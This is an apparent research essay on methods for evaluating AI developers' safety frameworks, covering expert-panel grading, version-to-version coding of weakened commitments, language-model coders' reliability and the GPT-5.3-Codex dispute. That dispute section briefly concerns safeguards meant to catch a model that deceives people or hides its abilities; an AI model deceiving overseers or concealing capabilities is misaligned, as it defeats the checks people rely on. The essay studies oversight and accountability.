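The Summer 2026 edition of the index covers nine companies and much more than their frameworks. It has 37 indicators in six domains, including current harms, whistleblowing and plans for controlling superhuman AI. The Future of Life Institute compiled it in four steps:

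1. Staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public sources, and sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered.
2. They arranged the evidence in grading sheets, by company and indicator, next to relevant rules from the EU and American states.
3. A panel of seven experts in AI and its governance graded the companies in each domain from A+ to F. Panelists graded only the domains that matched their expertise, and could add comments.
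4. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, and so on down to 0 for an F), averaged the panelists' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

Panelists decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute publishes the averages but keeps individual grades confidential.

Anthropic had the highest overall average, 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral had the lowest, 0.33. The institute seems to round down when it converts averages to letters. Anthropic's 2.66 is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but it counts as a C+. OpenAI's average is 0.02 below the boundary for a C+, so its grade in the summary table fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, though it is still listed as a C+ elsewhere in the report. A reader who saw only the letters might think that OpenAI's practices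 had clearly become worse.

Averaging can also hide disagreement. Suppose four panelists grade a company's framework. If all four give it a D- (0.7), the average is a D-. If two give it an F (0) and two a C- (1.7), the average is 0.85, also a D-. The framework gets the same grade whether the panel agrees that it is poor or is split over whether it has any merit.

Averages of a few grades are also imprecise. If panelists' grades for a company have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, roughly the distance from a C to a B-, the average of four grades has a standard error of 0.6/√4 = 0.3. That is a full step on the scale, the same as the gap between OpenAI's C+ for its framework and Google DeepMind's C. The actual standard deviation may be smaller or larger, and nobody outside the institute can calculate it without the individual grades.

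### Grading companies that have no framework

The Future of Life Institute took its four indicators for safety frameworks, and much of the evidence, from SaferAI, but the panel did its own grading. Four of the nine companies had no framework to grade.

| Company | Published framework | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- |
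| xAI | Yes | D |
| Z.ai | No | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | F |
| Mistral | No | F |

The institute's written scale reserves an F for companies with "no credible framework," while a D means a weak framework with vague risk identification and mitigations. Read literally, the scale would give all four companies without a framework an F. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud averaged a D-, so at least one panelist gave each of them a grade above an F.

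Panelists credited these two companies with having dedicated safety teams. The companies without frameworks also got some credit for signing joint safety commitments, although these are "just for reference" according to the grading sheet, and one panelist dismissed them as generic. Signing alone doesn't explain the grades, since DeepSeek signed the same Chinese commitments as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud and still received an F.

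When a company has no text to grade, the grade has to measure something else, such as staffing or the panelist's general impression of the company. Panelists can also interpret missing evidence differently. In the governance domain, some found little to evaluate for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

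This matters to anyone who wants to use the grades as data on wording. The one-step gap between xAI and the two companies below it, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, does not measure a difference in clarity, because xAI has published a text with numerical definitions of catastrophic misuse and the other two have published no framework to compare with it. When letters are converted to numbers, the five companies with frameworks average 1.94, close to a C. Including the other four lowers the average to 1.23, a D.

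The institute grades companies, so it can reasonably fail those that publish no framework. If a company could avoid a bad grade by publishing nothing, it would have less reason to write a framework. A study of vagueness should instead code these companies as "no document."

### Fixed weights and free weights

Stelling and colleagues set their weights by their own judgment of each criterion's importance and published them, so readers who disagree can substitute others.

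For example, Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point when each of the four dimensions counts for 25 percent. The lead comes from governance, where Anthropic scored 49 and OpenAI 35. OpenAI averaged higher on the other three dimensions, 32.7 against 29.3, and would come first if governance counted for less than about 19 percent and the other three shared the rest equally. Without governance, G42 would fall from third place to fifth. A reader who cares mainly about the precision of risk thresholds might reasonably give governance less weight, so it is safer to say that Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly level than that Anthropic is ahead.

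This kind of check is impossible when panelists choose their own weights. Suppose two panelists agree that a company deserves a B (3.0) for identifying risks and a D (1.0) on each of the other three indicators. One weights all four equally and gets 1.5, between a D+ and a C-. The other gives risk identification as much weight as the rest combined and gets 2.0, a C. Their overall grades differ although they agree on every indicator. Panelists could also change their weights from one company to the next without noticing, for instance by giving governance more weight at a company whose boardroom disputes have been in the news.

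Still, there is a reason to let panelists choose their own weights. Under fixed weights, many small strengths can make up for a fatal flaw. If a framework sets excellent thresholds but nobody has to act when a model crosses them, the thresholds are worth very little, and a panelist can grade accordingly. A fixed weighted average would still award most of the points. Researchers can build a few such dependencies into a formula, for example by capping the score for thresholds when no action follows from them, but they have to anticipate each dependency.

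### What an outsider can check

| | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Quotations for each mark | Summaries for each indicator, usually with page numbers |
| Reasons | Written for each of 780 marks | A selection of panelists' remarks, without names |
| Individual marks | Published after review | Confidential |
| Weights | Published | Chosen by each panelist |
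| Agreement between scorers | Not reported | Not reported |

A reader who doubts a mark in SaferAI's assessment can find the quotation, read the reasoning, change the number and recalculate the total. Publishing this much detail also exposes mistakes. Naver, NVIDIA and Cohere received no more than 10 percent on any of the three criteria in the risk indicators group, yet the results table gives each of them 15 percent for the group. A weighted average cannot exceed its highest component, so the table either contains an error or follows a rule that isn't in the paper. The discrepancy changes each company's overall score by only about half a point, but nobody could have found it from the twelve totals alone.

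Readers of the index can check the evidence but not how panelists used it to reach a grade. The grading sheets are detailed enough to reveal problems. For example, the xAI sheet lists the August 2025 framework, although Zhu's corpus includes a version from December 2025. Every panelist received the same sheets, so adding panelists would not have corrected the omission, because averaging reduces only the errors that panelists make independently.

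Confidentiality presumably helps experts grade powerful companies candidly, but the institute could reveal more and still keep most of that benefit. For each company in each domain, it could publish all the grades in random order without names, or just the highest and lowest. Either would show whether the panelists behind a C agreed or were deeply divided. With so few panelists, readers might still guess who gave an unusually harsh grade, so publishing only the highest and lowest grades is safer.

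### For and against expert judgment

The best argument for using experts is that they can see how the parts of a framework work together. One panelist noted that xAI's framework had some useful thresholds, but the panel found that the company had named no one with the authority to act on them, and it judged the thresholds "effectively non-binding." Panelists also noticed that several developers made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. A coder who judged each sentence separately could rate all the thresholds as precise and miss both problems. Experts can also recognize when a technically specific promise is worthless, such as a commitment to run a test that every current model passes.

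Even a detailed rubric requires judgment. SaferAI's scorers had a checklist for every criterion and still had to decide whether a passage deserved 50 or 75. It is better for people who understand the subject to make such decisions.

The main argument against expert panels is that readers have to trust the experts without knowing how they reached their grades. A panelist may let a general opinion of a company influence every grade, which psychologists call a halo effect. Anthropic leads five of the index's six domains. Its practices may be generally better, but a halo effect would produce the same pattern, and readers can't tell the two apart from the published averages. SaferAI's scorers also knew which company they were scoring, though their written reasons make a biased mark easier to spot.

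Expertise doesn't guarantee consistency over time either. The Future of Life Institute keeps most of its indicators and panelists from one edition to the next, but one member of the summer panel was new. If a company's grade moves by one step, the company may have changed, the new panelist may grade differently, or a returning panelist may have had a change of mind. The institute could measure some of this inconsistency by having panelists regrade a few of the previous edition's sheets, with the dates removed and mixed in with the current ones.

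In a study of vagueness, trained coders can apply narrow codes to every commitment. Experts can then answer questions that require technical knowledge, such as whether a named test could show that a model had crossed a threshold.

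## Coding what changed between versions

Scorecards compare developers whose documents differ in length, format and purpose, so part of any gap between two scores comes from those differences. A coder can avoid much of this problem by comparing a developer's policy with its own earlier versions, which requires no weighting scheme and no judgment of another developer's policy. For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included the sentence "In the security context, we will delete model weights," and version 3.0 has no such promise.

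Some problems remain. Developers reorganize their documents, so the coder has to find out where each promise went. The time between versions varies from ten days (two xAI drafts) to two years (Naver's two frameworks), so a count of changes per revision isn't a rate of change. Developers with only one version can't be included. Developers that started with precise wording also have the most room to become vaguer, since a framework that never contained a number can't lose one. Readers therefore can't use a measure of change to tell whose current framework is the vaguest.

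### Tracing each commitment

Zhu made the first systematic count of such changes. The corpus has nineteen pairs of consecutive labeled versions. Zhu set aside five for which Anthropic had published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, along with two others, and coded the remaining twelve as follows:

1. List the commitments in the earlier version and sort them into nine categories, such as triggers, disclosure and security.
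2. Find each commitment's counterpart in the later version, meaning the passage that covers the same category and the same object. A new section number or new wording doesn't break the match.
3. Search the later version for commitments that have no counterpart in the earlier one.
4. Give each commitment one of six outcomes.

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Retained | No material change |
| Strengthened | More demanding in at least one respect and less demanding in none |
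| Weakened | Less demanding in at least one respect, even if more demanding in another |
| Removed | No counterpart in the later version |
| Relocated | Survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations |
| Added | No counterpart in the earlier version |

A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, trigger, actor, strength of obligation, disclosure or consequence. Renumbering doesn't count, and neither does rewording that keeps the same strength.

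Matching commitments between versions takes judgment. Anthropic's version 2.2 required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in Effective Compute, and version 3.0 has no such trigger. Zhu first coded the commitment as removed, then recoded it as weakened after deciding that its counterpart was a new schedule of risk reports every three to six months. This choice doesn't affect the main result, which combines removed and weakened commitments. But a study of vagueness would need the counterpart, because a removed commitment has no later wording to code.

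### Which way the changes went

The twelve pairs produced 710 rows, one for each commitment in each pair. In 306 of them, a commitment from the earlier version changed materially. Zhu coded 230 of these, or 75 percent, as weakened, removed or relocated. Those 230 are about 43 percent of all the earlier commitments. Another 43 percent stayed materially the same, and 14 percent became stronger.

Anthropic accounts for 117 of the 306 changes. Giving each of the seven developers equal weight lowers the share from 75 to 71 percent, and only Meta's own share is below half.

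The figure also depends on two coding rules. When a commitment becomes stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu codes it as weakened. Coding all such changes as strengthened would lower the share to 58 percent.

The treatment of new commitments makes a larger difference. The 75 percent includes commitments that developers removed but not the 173 they added. If every addition counts as strengthening, the share of changes that weakened the frameworks falls to 230 of 479, or 48 percent. A fairer comparison might leave out additions, removals and relocations. Zhu gives enough detail to do this for eight pairs, where 148 of the 202 surviving commitments that changed, or 73 percent, became weaker. Developers also added 151 commitments in these pairs and removed or relocated 39.

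Developers mostly loosened the promises they retained from earlier versions, but they also made many new ones. More than a third of the additions come from Meta's 2026 revision, and Naver's additions are overcounted because its earlier text was only a summary. Whether the frameworks became weaker overall depends on how much the new promises are worth, which a count doesn't measure.

### What developers told their readers

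Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of a revision, such as a changelog or announcement post, would learn about each material change.

| Code | What readers could learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | The change and its direction | Meta's changelog states that "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Partially announced | The subject, but not what happened to it | Microsoft's changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence," without adding that the interval had doubled |
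| Silent | Nothing about the change | OpenAI's changelog omits a new footnote that ordinarily exempts certain derived models from additional safety measures |

xAI published no account of any of its revisions, which leaves eight pairs with 392 material changes. Developers announced 140 of these, partially announced 134 and were silent on 118. On a strict reading, which counts partial announcements as silent, the silent share is 64 percent (95 percent interval 59 to 69). On a lenient reading it is 30 percent (26 to 35). Leaving out xAI flatters the industry, since counting its 88 changes as silent would raise the strict figure to 71 percent.

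Splitting one commitment into three can raise the silent share, so Zhu also counted by section of the framework. The strict share was 49 percent of 170 sections, and the lenient share was 20 percent. This count is generous because a single announced change makes the whole section count as announced. When Zhu counted a section as silent if more than half of its changes were silent, the strict share was 58 percent.

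These figures don't show that developers were hiding anything, and Zhu makes no claim about motive. The new text is public, and anyone with both versions can compare them. The Midas Project, for which Gallagher writes, logs changes to AI companies' safety policies on a dashboard called Watchtower.

On the strict reading, developers were silent about 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52 percent of those that strengthened one. Zhu's test gives a p-value of 0.022, but it treats every change as independent, and changes made in one revision are related. Comparing whole pairs is safer. Developers were silent about weakenings more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight pairs, which would happen by chance about 3.5 percent of the time in that direction, or 7 percent in either direction. Four of those seven pairs contain four or fewer strengthenings, so their rates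 are very uncertain. On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears, at 33 against 30 percent. The finding therefore depends on the distinction between announced and partially announced changes, which Zhu's coders disagreed on most.

### Whether a changelog helps

Zhu compared itemized changelogs with narrative accounts such as blog posts, which seem likely to give readers less information. On the strict reading, 61 percent of changes were silent in the five pairs with an itemized account and 70 percent in the three with a narrative one. A permutation test found no significant difference (p = 0.13), but with only eight pairs it could have detected only a large one.

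Zhu suggests that the number of separate items in the account matters more than its form or length. Across the eight pairs, the rank correlation between the silent share and the number of items is −0.58, compared with −0.24 for the number of words. This evidence is also thin, because with eight pairs a correlation has to reach about 0.74 in either direction to pass the usual 5 percent test. When Zhu divided the number of items by the number of material changes, the correlation shrank to −0.13.

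A long account of changes can still be incomplete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 is more than 14,000 words long and explains at length why the company loosened its commitments, yet on the strict reading, 58 of the 86 material changes were silent. One of these silent changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

A redline is designed to show every change. To check this, Zhu coded one of Anthropic's redlined revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes, all marked. Zhu therefore gives redlined revisions a silent share of zero. Readers who had only the two written summaries would have missed two of the changes on the strict reading, which normally requires a text from Anthropic to state a change's direction. No text from Anthropic does so for those two, so the zero is partly a matter of definition.

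### Before and after January 2026

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and Zhu split the results at that date.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with an account | 3 | 5 |
| Silent, strict reading | 60% | 67% |
| Silent, lenient reading | 23% | 35% |
| Traced changes that weaken, remove or relocate (all 12 pairs) | 78% | 72% |

These figures cannot show the law's effect because the two groups do not contain the same developers. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the second group, and OpenAI appears only in the first. Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both. On the strict reading, Anthropic's silent share rose from 56 to 67 percent, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 percent.

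Other rules were also changing. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the EU's obligations for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, with enforcement starting a year later. Google DeepMind's version 3.0, which is in the "before" group, was published in September 2025, after those obligations began. Developers may also have prepared for SB 53 before it took effect. SB 53's duty to justify changes may not have covered the largest revision in the "after" group, Anthropic's version 3.0, because Anthropic uses a separate document to comply.

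Even if developers had complied fully, they might have left just as many changes unmentioned. The text of SB 53 archived by AGORA requires "a justification for that modification," and a developer can justify a revision without listing what changed. Measure 1.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, goes further and requires a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated," but a sentence such as "we adjusted the update cadence" might satisfy it. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. A regulator could then check the list against the two versions.

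### Models as coders

An agent built on Anthropic's Claude first coded all 710 rows, giving quotations and reasons. Checks of 2,130 quoted fields against the source texts showed that the quotations were accurate, but not that the codes were right. Zhu, the only human coder, reviewed 244 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after checking 45 of them and changing one.

That review changed only four outcome codes. Zhu then had the same model code all 710 rows three more times without seeing the earlier codes. At least one run disagreed with the reviewed codes on 249 rows. Zhu re-examined those rows, had fresh copies of the model code them again, and settled the remaining disagreements. These steps changed 43 outcome codes. The independent runs were a much better check than reviewing existing codes.

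Two other Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, also coded a sample of 50 rows. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for each check. The last column covers only rows where the coder had to choose among announced, partially announced and silent.

| Comparison | Rows | Material or not | Outcome | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three runs with each other | 710 | 0.92 to 0.94 | 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
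| Three runs with the final codes | 710 | 0.94 to 0.95 | 0.91 to 0.92 | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| Fresh copies with the re-examined codes | 249 disputed | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Opus and Sonnet with the final codes | 50 | 0.94 and 1.00 | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0.59 and 0.60 |
| Opus and Sonnet with each other | 50 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The coders agreed on 93 percent of the disputed rows. The score is still only 0.43 because about 93 percent of those rows are material, so chance alone would produce 87 percent agreement. The rows were also the hardest to code, since Zhu picked ones on which coders had disagreed. The low score shows that the coders had trouble recognizing the few immaterial changes in this group, but not that materiality codes are unreliable in general.

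The low figures for announcement are more worrying. Opus and Sonnet reached only about 0.6 on the 33 rows that involved the choice, below Krippendorff's lower limit. Nearly all the disagreements concern whether a change was announced or partially announced. For example, Anthropic's post about version 3.0 says the company is moving to "more realistic unilateral commitments." It is unclear whether this wording announces the removal of the promise to delete model weights. Zhu first coded the removal as partially announced and later as announced.

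Decisions like this one had a large effect on some results but not on others.

| Result | Before re-examination | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Silent, strict reading | 67% | 64% |
| Silent, lenient reading | 53% | 30% |
| Traced changes that weaken, remove or relocate | 77% | 75% |
| Silent weakenings and strengthenings, strict reading | 75% and 50% | 70% and 52% |
| p-value for narrative against itemized accounts | 0.071 | 0.13 |

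The lenient share fell by 23 points, mainly because Zhu moved 84 changes from silent to partially announced. Its published interval, 26 to 35 percent, covers only the uncertainty from the limited number of changes, so it badly understates how much the result depends on the coder. The strict share hardly moved, because it counts both codes as silent. The share of changes that weaken a commitment was also fairly stable. On the 50-row sample, it was 85 percent under Zhu's codes and 77 to 78 percent under the other two models' codes.

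### How much agreement between models proves

Every coder except Zhu was a Claude model, and related models may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third for random errors. Errors matched more often between models from the same company and between more accurate models. A high alpha between Claude models is therefore weaker evidence than the same alpha between people who have never worked together. On announcement status, Opus and Sonnet agreed with each other (0.79) much more than with Zhu's final codes (about 0.6), perhaps because they shared a reading that Zhu did not.

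Agreement with the final codes isn't fully independent either, because Zhu re-examined rows where the three runs' codes differed from Zhu's and changed many to match. Alpha between the runs and Zhu's announcement codes on all 710 rows then rose from about 0.70 to 0.85, but those changes were bound to produce some of the rise.

Claude also coded the policy of its own maker, Anthropic. The results don't show that it was lenient, since 88 percent of Anthropic's traced changes received one of the three unfavorable outcomes, compared with 67 percent for everyone else. Repeating the coding with another company's model could have tested for leniency directly.

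Some evidence also supports using models. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models and three doctoral students apply the same codebooks to texts from 14 political science studies. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and the models disagreed most on texts that also divided the students. When the researchers clarified an underspecified codebook, agreement rose among people and between people and models.

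That result may not carry over to Zhu's coding, because those tasks involved yes-or-no questions about single texts. Zhu's coders had to compare two versions of a policy, then search the developer's account and choose among several codes. If the result does carry over, human coders would also have struggled to separate announced from partially announced changes, and the problem is more with the codebook than with Claude.

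Zhu calls the lack of independent human coding the study's most serious limitation and has released the 50-row sample with its instructions. At ten minutes a row, one person could code it in a little over eight hours. Fifty rows would be too few to estimate alpha precisely for announcement status, but enough to show whether people systematically read the rules differently from Claude.

### SaferAI's list of changes

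While Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI were scoring the frameworks, xAI replaced its February 2025 version with an August 2025 one, and Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 with 3.0. The team lists changes in these revisions, quoting the old and new text for each and naming the criteria on which the developer lost marks.

xAI, for example, had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. The August version states only that xAI "may also provide" unredacted versions of its publications to vetted outside testers or government agencies. The February version also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and the August version says "we may notify." Google DeepMind had two separate cyberattack thresholds with quantitative benchmarks, and replaced them with one shared definition.

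The list has two entries for xAI and five for Google DeepMind, and all seven are changes for the worse. Zhu's counts for the same revisions are more mixed.

| Revision | Entries in SaferAI's list | Weakened, removed or relocated (Zhu) | Strengthened (Zhu) | Added (Zhu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 2 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 5 | 17 | 7 | 8 |

SaferAI's entries are broader than Zhu's rows, since one entry covers several cases of "may," so the totals aren't directly comparable. SaferAI was also documenting losses, which can't show whether a revision weakened or strengthened commitments overall. Zhu traced every commitment and found more weakenings than strengthenings in both revisions. The two studies aren't independent, though, because Zhu took some of the examples that guided the coding from SaferAI's list.

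SaferAI's list is more useful for studying vagueness because its headings identify the kind of loss, whereas Zhu's single code, "weakened," would cover all seven entries. Three entries concern reduced specificity, precision or transparency, and two concern discretionary language. The other two are a weaker commitment to outside testing and a new provision that lets Google DeepMind weigh its risks against those of competitors.

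### Why weaker wording isn't always vaguer

A promise becomes weaker when it requires less of the developer, and vaguer when readers can tell in fewer cases whether it was kept. The invented revisions below show that strength and vagueness can change independently.

| Earlier wording | Later wording | Strength | Vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will test models every month" | "We will test models every year" | Weaker | No change |
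| "We will test models every month" | "We will test models regularly" | Weaker | Vaguer |
| "We will report incidents promptly" | "We will report incidents within 90 days" | Probably weaker | More precise |
| "We will test for cyberattack risks" | "We will test for cyberattack and other severe risks" | Stronger | Vaguer |

The 75 percent therefore doesn't measure the share of changes that made frameworks vaguer. Some weakenings are like the one in the first row. Zhu notes that thresholds repeatedly lost a number or another quantitative reference point, which made them vaguer, but doesn't count these losses or the cases where a threshold gained one.

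Recoding only the 230 weakenings would not fix this, since the fourth row would be among the strengthened commitments. Others would be among the retained ones, because Zhu's codebook treats most changes to illustrative examples as immaterial, even when they leave readers less sure what a term covers.

### A test for growing vagueness

A test would also need a precision code for every commitment that has wording in both versions. The coder would rate each commitment's trigger, actor, scope, timing, disclosure and consequence separately as "vaguer," "more precise," "no change" or "mixed." Omissions and added discretion would keep their own codes.

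Coders should not know which passage is older, because those who expect frameworks to get vaguer may find what they expect. A script can remove dates and version numbers and label the two passages A and B at random, and the coder then decides which is vaguer. Zhu's released data already contains the passages from both versions. At two minutes per pair, one coder could compare 500 pairs in about 17 hours. At least two people should do so independently.

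The analyst should then count how many surviving commitments became vaguer and how many became more precise. The overall share of vague commitments does not show this, because it can also change when developers add or remove commitments.

| | Vague in the earlier version | Vague in the later version |
|---|---|---|
| 30 commitments that survive | 8 | 12 |
| 10 that the developer removes | 8 | none left |
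| 10 that the developer adds | not yet written | 2 |
| Whole framework | 16 of 40 (40%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |

The framework as a whole became slightly less vague because the developer dropped eight vague promises and added mostly precise ones. But among the promises it kept, the number of vague ones rose from 8 to 12. If five of the kept promises became vague and one became precise, the analyst should report "five vaguer, one more precise" alongside the overall fall from 40 to 35 percent. The counts describe how the developer edited its existing promises, and the percentages describe the document readers now have.

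To claim that developers in general are becoming vaguer, the analyst should count developers rather than commitments. Seven developers have published more than one labeled version. If each were equally likely to become vaguer or more precise, the chance that all seven would become vaguer is less than 1 percent, and the chance that at least six would is about 6 percent. So at the usual 5 percent level, the general claim would be unproven if even one developer became more precise.

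## What the scores do and do not measure

Agreement coefficients such as Krippendorff's alpha count every disagreement between coders as error. But careful readers should sometimes disagree about a vague text, so some of that disagreement may reflect the vagueness the researcher wants to measure. A team that settles every dispute and publishes only the final codes discards this evidence.

### Readers who disagree about privacy policies

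Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues (2015), in *Disagreeable Privacy Policies*, asked three groups the same nine questions about what companies do with personal data. The groups were privacy experts, graduate students in law and public policy, and crowd workers who stood in for typical internet users. All three groups read the same policies from shopping, news and entertainment companies. Wilson, Schaub and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Annotations for Websites' Privacy Policies*, report that there were only six policies.

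The groups largely agreed about some practices, such as certain kinds of data collection and deletion, but often disagreed about whether a company shared data with others. The experts also disagreed among themselves, which suggests that the disagreement came more from the policies' wording than from the crowd workers' inexperience or haste. Reidenberg and colleagues conclude that the policies are so ambiguous that they could count as legally unfair and deceptive.

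Wilson and colleagues then ran a larger study. Five graduate students experienced in reading privacy policies each answered nine questions about each of 26 policies, for a total of 234 policy-question pairs. The researchers counted an answer as settled if at least four of the five students gave it.

| Question | Settled: yes | Settled: unclear or not addressed | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the site collect contact information? | 26 | 0 | 0 |
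| Does it share contact information? | 9 | 0 | 17 |
| Does it share financial information? | 3 | 4 | 19 |
| Does it share health information? | 0 | 25 | 1 |
| All nine questions | 77 | 103 | 54 |

Carelessness doesn't explain this pattern, because the same five people agreed on every policy when the question was about collecting contact information. If each reader had a 90 percent chance of answering a clear question correctly, at least four of the five would be right 92 percent of the time, leaving about two of the 26 policies unsettled. On the question about sharing financial information, 19 policies were unsettled.

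The questions may have caused some of the disagreement, though. On sharing, readers had to decide whether a company shared data only to provide its core service, for other purposes, or for other purposes with the user's explicit consent, and more options give readers more ways to disagree. A researcher could merge the three options and count again. If most of the 19 cases disappeared, then in those cases the readers had agreed that the company shares data and disagreed only about its purpose or the user's consent.

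On health information, by contrast, the readers agreed almost perfectly, but they agreed that the policies contained no answer to the question. High agreement therefore doesn't prove that a text is clear, as Wilson and colleagues point out. They also merged "unclear" with "not addressed" because crowd workers struggled to tell the two apart, so their totals don't show how many of the 103 cases involve vague wording and how many involve missing information.

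In *Taking disagreements into consideration*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of machine-learning models that analyze privacy policies. These models are usually designed to give one consensus answer, without accounting for how much the human coders differed.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Readers can also disagree when each finds the text clear, and an "unclear" option will not detect that. Something close to this happened in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The framework connects that rating to safeguards against misalignment, which should catch a model that deceives people or hides its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project alleged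 OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53.

OpenAI replied that its framework didn't require the safeguards in this case. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, quotes the note OpenAI published with the model. OpenAI calls its own wording "ambiguous" and acknowledges that readers could think a High cybersecurity rating was enough to trigger the safeguards. It says it meant to require them when the capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods.

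Mowshowitz reads the clause as unambiguous, and Gallagher reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, does too. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also wrote that it didn't look ambiguous. An earlier reading is perhaps more useful, because nobody yet had a stake in the answer. In April 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers these safeguards. That fits the critics' reading, but Stein-Perlman was listing categories, not asking whether autonomy was a further condition.

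A coder can code the clause once under each reading.

| | Critics' reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High cybersecurity capability | High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy |
| Can readers tell whether this model met it? | Yes, because OpenAI rated the model High | Not with confidence, because no definitive test of autonomy exists |
| Obligation | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
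| Did OpenAI have to apply them? | Yes | Disputed |

Both sides treat the obligation as firm, since OpenAI's note on the model refers to safeguards that the *Preparedness Framework* requires. The framework's introduction is less firm. It describes safeguards "we expect to need," which is wording on the second rung of Zhu's ladder.

The cybersecurity trigger is also vague. OpenAI's definition of High depends on phrases such as "reasonably hardened targets," and readers could disagree about which targets qualify. The vagueness didn't matter for GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI applied the High rating itself, as a precaution, when it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

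Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI should have been equally cautious about autonomy. The company told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. It also acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure the capability. So people who accept OpenAI's reading could still disagree about whether the company had to show that the model lacked autonomy or the critics had to show that the model had it.

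The clause is ambiguous because it can be read as having one condition or two. OpenAI can settle this with one sentence, and has said it will make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions. That edit would remove the ambiguity, but it would also weaken the clause, because fewer models would trigger it, and make it vaguer, because the trigger would depend on a capability that nobody can measure well. A coder who recorded only that OpenAI had "clarified" the clause would miss both effects.

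For the current text, the coder should keep codes for two readings in the data. The coder shouldn't use OpenAI's explanation to choose between them, because people who relied on the framework before February 2026 didn't have it. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's compliance with the safeguard in this clause was in question again.

The dispute alone is weak evidence that the clause is unclear. OpenAI could face a penalty if the clause clearly required the safeguards, so it had a reason to call the wording ambiguous. People who found the clause confusing had little reason to write about it, so the critics are not a random sample of readers.

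A small experiment would be more informative. A researcher could remove OpenAI's name, give the relevant pages to ten people who haven't followed the dispute, and ask whether the company must apply the safeguards to a model with High cybersecurity capability and no long-range autonomy. If nine said yes, the Wilson interval would be 0.60 to 0.98 and OpenAI's claim that the text is ambiguous would be hard to defend, while a five-to-five split would support it.

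### Is it the codebook or the text?

When two coders disagree about a real passage, the text may be vague, the codebook may be poor, or one of the coders may have been tired. Four easy checks help separate these causes.

Mixing in control passages whose correct codes are obvious can help show how much of the disagreement comes from the real passages themselves. Suppose the coders agree on 19 of 20 controls but only 28 of 40 real passages. If the real passages were as easy as the controls, we would expect about two disagreements among them instead of twelve. This suggests that most of the disagreement comes from the real passages. But with only 20 controls, the true rate of agreement on control passages could be as low as 76 percent, and at that rate we would expect nine or ten disagreements among 40 passages. Using 50 controls would make the comparison much more convincing.

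Invented controls also tend to be shorter and simpler than real text, which makes them easier to code for reasons unrelated to vagueness. It is better to edit a real passage. For example, the researcher could change "we will test the model as appropriate" to "we will test the model before release" and leave the rest of the paragraph unchanged. If one group of coders disagrees about the original and another group agrees about the edited version, "as appropriate" probably caused the disagreement.

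Coders can also recode some passages a few weeks later without seeing their earlier answers. If one coder always chooses "vague" and the other always chooses "precise," they are probably following different rules, which a clearer codebook may fix. If both change their minds, the passage is more likely to be borderline. Similarly, Zhu ran the same model three times. The runs agreed with each other somewhat better than with Zhu's codes on whether a developer had announced a change, which suggests that the model and Zhu were partly following different rules.

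Certainty ratings can help explain why coders disagree. Zhu's first pass also gave every row a confidence grade, and Zhu then individually reviewed each material change with a low grade. Wilson and colleagues suggest letting readers rate how difficult a question was. When two coders disagree and both are unsure, the case is probably borderline, but if both are confident, they more likely understood either the rule or the passage differently. Some coders are confident about everything, so each rating should be compared with that coder's own average.

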